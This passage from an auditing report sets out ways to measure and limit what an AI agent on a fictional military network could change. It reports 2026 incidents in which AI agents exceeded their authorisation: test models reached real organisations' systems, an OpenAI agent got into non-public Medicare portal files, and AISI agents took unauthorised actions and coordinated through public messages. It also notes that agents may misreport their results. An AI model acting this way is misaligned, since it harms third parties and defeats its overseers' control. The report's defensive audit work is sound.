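A response time of this length has some precedent. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the 30 minutes start when the staff are paged. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July.

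A drone flying the wrong way is much easier to notice than a stolen password, so 45 minutes is a reasonable guess for this system. It would be a poor guess for small changes to supply records, which staff might not discover until a delivery failed to arrive.

### Systems fed by hand

Six of the 24 systems without working connections, including the artillery system, receive data that clerks retype from systems the agent can change. The agent can influence the data in these six systems but can't control the systems themselves, so the auditor lists them separately.

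Adding the six to the writable systems would raise the count from 11 to 17 and the weighted reach from 36% to 50%. Most of the increase in weighted reach would come from the artillery system, which the agent can't send orders to.

### Four headquarters with the same model

Three other headquarters use the same model, and the agent in each can also write to 11 systems. Five of those systems are common to all four headquarters, and each headquarters has six of its own. Together, the four agents can therefore write to 5 + (4 × 6) = 29 systems, not 44.

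The headquarters share five systems, including the convoy system, but each has its own drone and radar systems. The four agents can therefore reach nine tasking systems, not 12. If a fault affected all four agents at once and each headquarters took 45 minutes to stop its agent, the agents could redirect 48 drones.

The auditor shouldn't turn the 29 into a percentage until somebody has merged the four headquarters' lists. Dividing by 60 would leave out systems that are only on the other headquarters' lists, and dividing by 240 would count the shared systems four times.

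| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Advertised systems | 60, including 5 tasking systems |
| Systems with working connections | 36, of which 24 are on the agent's network |
| Systems the agent can read | 18 |
| Systems it can write to directly | 7, including 2 tasking systems |
| Systems it can write to in all | 11, including 3 tasking systems |
| Share of advertised systems it can write to | 18% |
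| Weighted reach | 36% with a tasking weight of 10, 24% with a weight of 3 |
| Harm without anyone's approval, in 45 minutes | 15 orders, redirecting up to 12 drones |
| Systems it can influence only through clerks | 6, including 1 tasking system |
| Systems writable by the agents in all four headquarters | 29, including 9 tasking systems |

### Which assumption matters most

GAO's *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis* describes how to test a cost estimate by changing one assumption at a time while holding the others constant. The same method works for a blast radius. The auditor first changes the weight of a tasking system, then checks what happens without the path through the workflow server.

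Engineers could keep the server and still remove that path by making it run each workflow with the permissions of whoever wrote the workflow. The agent could then write only to its original seven systems. With a weight of 10, its reach would fall to 25 of 105, or 24%.

| Weight of a tasking system (invented) | Reach with the server path | Reach without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 60, or 18% | 7 of 60, or 12% |
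| 3 | 17 of 70, or 24% | 11 of 70, or 16% |
| 10 | 38 of 105, or 36% | 25 of 105, or 24% |
| 30 | 98 of 205, or 48% | 65 of 205, or 32% |

The weight affects the percentage most. Raising it from 1 to 30 adds 30 percentage points if the server path is open, while closing the path at a weight of 10 subtracts only 12. But the weight is the commander's judgment, which testing can't settle. Of the assumptions that can be checked, the server's permissions matter most.

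The table shows 24% twice, once where the agent can reach three tasking systems and the auditor has given them a low weight, and once where it can reach only two and the weight is high. A commander who saw 24% this month and 36% last month couldn't tell whether engineers had closed the path or the auditor had changed the weight. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in a review of scores that combine several measures, recommend using such a score together with its components. Here that means giving the commander the counts of 11 and three as well as the percentage.

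GAO's *The Limitations of Sensitivity Analysis* points out that changing one assumption at a time doesn't reveal the whole range of possible results. The auditor's main estimate is 36%. Either change alone leaves it at 18% or higher, but both together lower it to 12%. The assumptions also interact, since closing the server path removes about 7 points at a weight of 1 and 16 at a weight of 30.

The auditor can find the most important entries on the access list by removing each one in turn. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) includes a test of this kind for its country rankings. Removing the share of energy from low-carbon sources shifted the rankings more than removing any other indicator, which few readers would have expected of an index about AI.

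When the tasking weight is 10, losing access to an ordinary database lowers the agent's reach from 36% to 35%, and losing access to the drone system lowers it to 27%. The workflow server has a weight of only 1, but losing access to it lowers the agent's reach to 23% because the agent also loses the four systems behind it.

The server's permissions are therefore the first thing to check. GAO's *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* advises always including assumptions made for lack of knowledge. If the auditor has only assumed that the server uses its own permissions, the result at a weight of 10 is a range from 24% to 36%. A harmless test workflow would show whether the assumption is correct.

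None of these changes to the weights or the server affects the 12 drones, because the agent reaches the drone system directly. If engineers close the server path, the headquarters' weighted score falls by a third, but the agent can still redirect every drone without anyone's approval. If the drone unit requires an officer's approval for each order, the agent can no longer redirect any drones by itself. The score stays the same, however, because the agent still has the right to submit drone orders and the score doesn't account for approvals.

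If the headquarters can afford only one of these repairs, it should probably choose officer approval of drone orders, at least if officers have time to check each one. At 20 orders an hour, one officer would have three minutes per order. Closing the server path may also be cheap, but the engineers should first find out which of the agent's jobs depend on it. They should be more careful about removing read access. Jarmak cites a summary of a year of agent deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences.

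### Two ways to misreport the results

The OECD paper *Composite indicators of country performance* warns that combined scores can be "misleading and easily manipulated". Someone could misrepresent this estimate without changing any of its numbers.

A critic of the program would be wrong to write that one AI model "controls 44 command systems, more than a third of the network". The correct total is 29, because 44 includes the shared systems four times. "More than a third" is the weighted reach of one agent in one headquarters, where it can write to 18% of the advertised systems. "Controls" is also too strong, since the convoy commander and the radar officer can refuse the agent's orders.

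The agent can write to 11 of the 24 systems on its own network, or 46%, including four that it reaches through the workflow server. The program's own office could instead report that the AI "can change only 12% of the headquarters' systems", which is 7 divided by 60. That figure leaves out the four systems reached through the workflow server, and its total includes 36 systems that the agent can't reach (24 without working connections and 12 on another network).

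Even the correct figure of 18% would fall if the office announced more connections without building them. Adding 40 systems to its plans would lower the agent's share from 11 of 60 to 11 of 100, or 11%, but the agent could still redirect all 12 drones.

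## Testing, reporting and updating the estimate

The estimate for the fictional headquarters relies on boundaries that might not hold. The auditor assumed, for example, that the agent can't reach the second network and that the radar system rejects any order its officer hasn't approved. In three cases in 2026, AI agents went further than the people responsible for them had expected.

### Three cases from 2026

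Anthropic tests the hacking skill of its Claude models in simulated networks. The company told the models they had no internet access, and believed this, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left a route open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model got into the real systems of one of three outside organisations. In the worst case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. By the time of publication, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

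In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer at a public software project rejected an agent's malicious code. No agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

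In the third case, in June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal denied it some of the information it was looking for. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister said there was no sign of a broader compromise, but that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

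Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows how slowly news of the breach travelled, using a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. Agency staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

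The timeline also shows that the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data during one of its visits to other government websites. The deputy prime minister had described these visits as "entirely normal". An auditor should record failed attempts because they show what an agent will try and which controls work.

### What carries over to classified networks

We can infer very little from the rates in these cases about how often a staff agent would misbehave. AISI found unauthorised actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, partly because the two organisations counted different things under different conditions. Both had also switched off the usual safeguards and told the models to break into something. The Medicare agent's task was much closer to staff work, but that agent also lacked the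 safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Secret military networks normally have no direct connection to the public internet, so an agent on one could not easily reach a stranger's website. It could still reach other organisations' systems on the same network, some of which are old. The targeting database that held the outdated record of the Iranian school is a legacy system, as the Medicare portal was.

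The cases are better evidence about the people who run and defend systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's August 2026 notice lists poorly enforced boundaries among the conditions that make unsafe actions by agents more likely. Anthropic's instructions stated a boundary that its staff believed was in place, but nobody had checked it. Military staff could make the same mistake about a firewall between two secret networks.

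The Australian agency and the two organisations that Anthropic reached all learned of the break-ins from the company whose model was responsible. On a classified network, the company that built the model may have no access to the logs, and the military would then have to find the problem itself.

### Comparing the access list with the logs

The easiest test is to compare the AI's listed rights with several months of logs. If the logs contain an action that the list doesn't allow, the list is incomplete. If no logged action uses a right, the auditor should either test that right or ask whether the AI needs it. OpenAI recommends keeping enough detail to distinguish an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorised effect that occurred.

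The auditor has to compare logs from several systems, because an AI's actions may appear under another name. When the agent in the fictional headquarters changes a radar order through the workflow server, the radar system records the server's account, so a search there for the agent's account would find nothing. The auditor can trace these changes to the agent by comparing the time it submitted each workflow with the times of the changes the server made immediately afterwards.

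Log comparison misses unused rights, and it also fails if the search leaves out some of the logs. Anthropic's July review missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting records for outside investigators. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

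Before reading any logs, the auditor should list every system that ought to produce them and confirm that the collection includes each system's records. If an AI does most of the reading, a person should also check a random sample of the entries it passed over.

### Trying permitted and forbidden actions

Logs show only what the AI has done, so the auditor needs to test what else it could do on a replica, a copy of the network with dummy data and no connection to real units. Using the AI's account, the auditor tries to read from each system, edit its data, change its permissions and send it an order. For the 24 systems on the fictional agent's network, this takes 96 attempts, which a script could make in minutes.

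The auditor can use the access list to predict the result of each attempt. For instance, 18 of the 24 attempts to read should succeed and six should fail. If a seventh fails, the list overstates the agent's reach. If only five fail, the agent has read access that nobody knew about. The auditor should check each result in the receiving system, since an agent may report success when nothing happened, or failure when an order went through.

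The attempts should include indirect ones, such as a workflow that tries to change the radar system's settings. The auditor should also run several copies of the agent together, because testing one copy at a time would miss interactions between them. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left.

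Before running an agent in the replica, testers should try to connect to outside systems from every machine in it. Anthropic's test environment was also supposed to be sealed, but it wasn't.

Replicas are usually tidier than real networks. They may lack a forgotten account, or a temporary firewall exception that somebody made during an exercise and never removed. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), faces a similar problem with simulated combat. In the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its director writes that testers cannot feasibly test every combat scenario live and must keep checking simulations against the results of physical tests.

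An auditor can do the same by repeating a random sample of harmless attempts on the real network. If 20 attempts all give the same result as in the replica, the replica could still be wrong about as many as 14% of the rights on a long list, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Where there is a safe way to do so, the auditor should use the real network to test every right to task a weapon, and sample only the less dangerous rights.

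### Looking for missed paths

The tests so far cover only the routes that the auditor thought of. An independent team can look for others, starting with only the AI's account and the names of the systems the AI should not be able to control. The auditor should withhold the access graph from the team at first, because people who have seen it tend to search the routes it shows.

Comparing the two sets of results gives a rough estimate of how many paths both have missed. Suppose the auditor has found 12 indirect paths and the team finds 10, eight of which were already on the auditor's graph. The auditor had found 80% of the team's paths. If that is also true of all paths, there are about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 in total. Together they have found 14, so there is probably about one more.

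This calculation assumes that every path is equally easy to find. In practice, both searches are likely to find the easy paths and miss the hard ones, so 15 is probably too low. The estimate would be especially misleading if a misaligned agent were better than the human team at finding flaws.

The team's time also limits what it can find. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that when two auditors examine a large environment, they make real findings in the areas they had time to reach. Krell sells security services and gives no data, but his point is hard to dispute. A report that the team "found no path to the artillery" should include how many days the team searched and which systems it never examined.

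### Timing a real revocation

The 45-minute response time in the worked estimate was a guess, and a drill can replace it with a measurement. Without warning the staff on duty, the auditor has the agent's account send harmless dummy orders that are obviously wrong. The auditor measures the time from the first order until every receiving system refuses the account. The auditor should also record when someone noticed the orders and when an administrator began to act, because those delays have different remedies.

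OpenAI advises companies to hold such drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, and to include an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It also recommends writing down in advance who responds, how to stop the agent, and what has to happen before it resumes work. In a headquarters, the conditions for resuming work could easily cause an argument, since the staff officer who needs the agent may outrank the administrator who stopped it.

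AISI's incident shows why timing has to start when the unauthorised activity begins. The institute responded well, ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour of its security alert. But the activity began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July. In the formula for effects before a stop, *v* was about an hour and *n* may have been as long as three days. AISI detected the activity after the fact through its general security monitoring, and is now adding a way to monitor each test as it runs.

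A drill held on a quiet weekday with experienced staff can understate the response time. At night the administrator might be asleep, and under jamming they might be unable to reach the receiving system. Several drills at different times would be better, and the auditor should report the slowest response time along with the typical one. Each drill measures only the kind of fault it imitates, so altered supply records need a separate drill.

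### What the Pentagon's test office has data on

DOT&E assesses whether military systems work in realistic conditions, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Its operational cyber tests examine how well a unit can carry out its mission during an attack on its networks. That is related to blast radius, but a system could pass such a test because the unit kept working through the attack, and still give an AI account far too much access.

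The office's report for fiscal year 2025 shows how little data there can be even on the mission itself. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* assesses a planned set of connected systems for US Cyber Command's offensive and defensive operations, with six main components, including one for command and control. Nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture that year or the year before. Some components had limited tests, mostly of cyber resilience, while users kept receiving new functions from them.

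As a result, DOT&E had "insufficient data" to make even a preliminary assessment of whether the architecture is effective, or to evaluate how well missions would survive a cyber attack. The military services' test agencies could not keep up with components that constantly release new software. DOT&E approved a test strategy late in the year and recommended regular testing from fiscal year 2026, as it had in its two previous annual reports.

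Testing each component separately would also miss any chain that runs between components, such as the fictional agent's path through the workflow server to the radars.

The evidence about JCWA doesn't apply directly to the systems most relevant here. Neither the Pentagon-wide nor the Army program list in the annual report has an entry named for Maven or NGC2. This is unsurprising because NGC2 was still an early prototype in 2025 and Maven was not yet a program of record. The next annual report should be more informative if it covers them.

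DOT&E also plans to use data from more sources, including contractors' tests and the Pentagon's security authorization process, and to build diagnostics into software to detect faults sooner. Those diagnostics could give an auditor better logs.

### A report that a commander can use

The main result should be a profile of counts, since a single score can hide the one right that matters. The report also has to show which counts come from tests and which from assumptions. For the fictional headquarters, it might contain these entries:

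| Entry | Contents (invented) |
|---|---|
| Subject | The planning agent, with its model version, accounts, network and date |
| Failure assumed | Somebody has planted instructions in the reports it reads |
| Profile | Reads 18 systems. Changes 7 directly and up to 4 more through the workflow server. Influences 6 through clerks |
| Tasking | Drones without approval. Convoys and radars with approval |
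| Worst effect without approval | Redirects 12 drones within 45 minutes |
| Main assumptions | The server uses its own permissions. Staff notice bad orders in 30 minutes |
| Tests passed | The drone system accepts the agent's orders. The second network refuses its connections |
| Untested links | The server's path to the radar system. The supplier's update service |
| Agent's owner | The division's operations officer |
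| Official accepting the risk | The division commander, for systems that only the division uses |
| Expiry | 90 days, or sooner after a listed change |

The report should give untested links as much space as the results. A commander who sees only "11 systems" will probably take the number as fact, although four of the 11 depend on an untested path. Listing that path also lets the commander see what another day of testing would settle.

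The owner and the official who accepts the risk should be different people, because the owner benefits from the agent's work. The official also needs authority over everyone who might be harmed. A division commander can reasonably accept the risk to the division's own drones, but the convoy system also serves three other headquarters, so someone with authority over all four should accept the risk to that system.

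An expiry date stops a decision from remaining in force after the facts behind it have changed. AISI's decision on internet access might have been sensible for the models it first tested, but there was no obvious point when somebody had to reconsider it.

### When to measure again

Some changes affect only one part of the estimate, so the auditor doesn't have to start from the beginning each time.

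| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new interface or data feed | Add the arrows and rerun the search |
| A new permission, role or shared login | Test the right in the replica and check its combinations with existing rights |
| A new model or model version | Repeat the tests with planted instructions and planted errors, and reconsider what the model could break into |
| Another headquarters starts using the model | Recalculate the union of systems reached |
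| Two platforms merge, or a unit moves to another network | Rebuild the access list for the affected systems |
| An approval step changes, or fewer people review orders | Retest the approval and time the reviewers |
| An incident, or a logged action that the list doesn't allow | Search for missing rows and run another revocation drill |

A new model is the easiest of these to overlook, because the account's permissions stay the same. The counts for a mistaken or manipulated agent may not change either. But a more skilful model could use a recorded flaw that its predecessor couldn't, so the count for a misaligned agent may rise immediately.

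People probably can't repeat all this by hand after every update, since DOT&E describes testers who can't keep pace with software releases. Much of it can be automated. The search takes less than a second, so a program could read the identity records each night, rebuild the graph and send the auditor only the differences. OpenAI suggests keeping any newly exposed action blocked until the person responsible has reviewed it, which would give the auditor time to look.

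The fixed expiry date is still necessary, because some changes leave no record. A clerk may start copying entries into another system, or a busy officer may begin approving drone orders in batches.

### Narrower access and lost usefulness

Removing a right that the agent never uses causes little disruption and can shrink the blast radius a great deal. The choice is harder when the agent sometimes needs the right, because tighter controls can stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks, as they did in the tests of Muruaga's gateway. OpenAI warns that if controls make legitimate work difficult, people may turn to tools with less oversight. For example, an officer who can't get an answer from the official agent might paste the question into an agent that no auditor has listed.

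Before anyone loses access, the auditor can estimate how many tasks the narrower permissions would block by checking them against last month's completed tasks. If removing the radar permission would have blocked six tasks out of 400, staff could probably do those six themselves. If it would have blocked 150, the commander needs a better reason to remove it.

Temporary access is often a good compromise. If the agent needs the radar system for two hours a week and its permission expires after each session, the radars are exposed for about 1% of the week. The blast radius during those two hours is as large as before, so the report should give both the maximum and the share of time it applies. The commander also needs to know whether the agent can renew the permission without asking anyone.

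Tasking rights that need no approval are the strongest candidates for removal, even at some cost in speed.

### Secrecy and outside review

A full report would tell an enemy which account to steal to redirect the drones and how long the staff would take to notice, so there is a good case for classifying it. But if only the program's own office can read the report, nobody without a stake in the program can challenge its assumptions.

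AI companies are experimenting with ways to let outsiders review confidential material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers work for METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic could have removed any part of their review or stopped its publication, though it made no redactions. Readers can trust the review more because it states these terms, but the reviewers could not have found a problem that the internal report left out.

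Later terms are more generous. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will get access similar to what Anthropic's risk team has, with exceptions such as user data and details of the models' design. Anthropic can't forbid publication and can ask for redactions only in categories defined beforehand. The redaction rule would suit a military well because officials could protect the name of a weapon system but not remove an embarrassing test result.

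The Medicare case showed the limits of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify the victims of such breaches, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. The government has since promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that can evaluate models independently, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

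For a US command network, DOT&E or GAO would be a natural reviewer, since both already handle classified material and neither runs the programs it examines. Their staff could read the full estimate, repeat a sample of the tests and publish a short statement. Without naming any system, the statement could give the date of the estimate, the number of tests that failed, how many of those failures the program has fixed, and whether an official has accepted the remaining risk.
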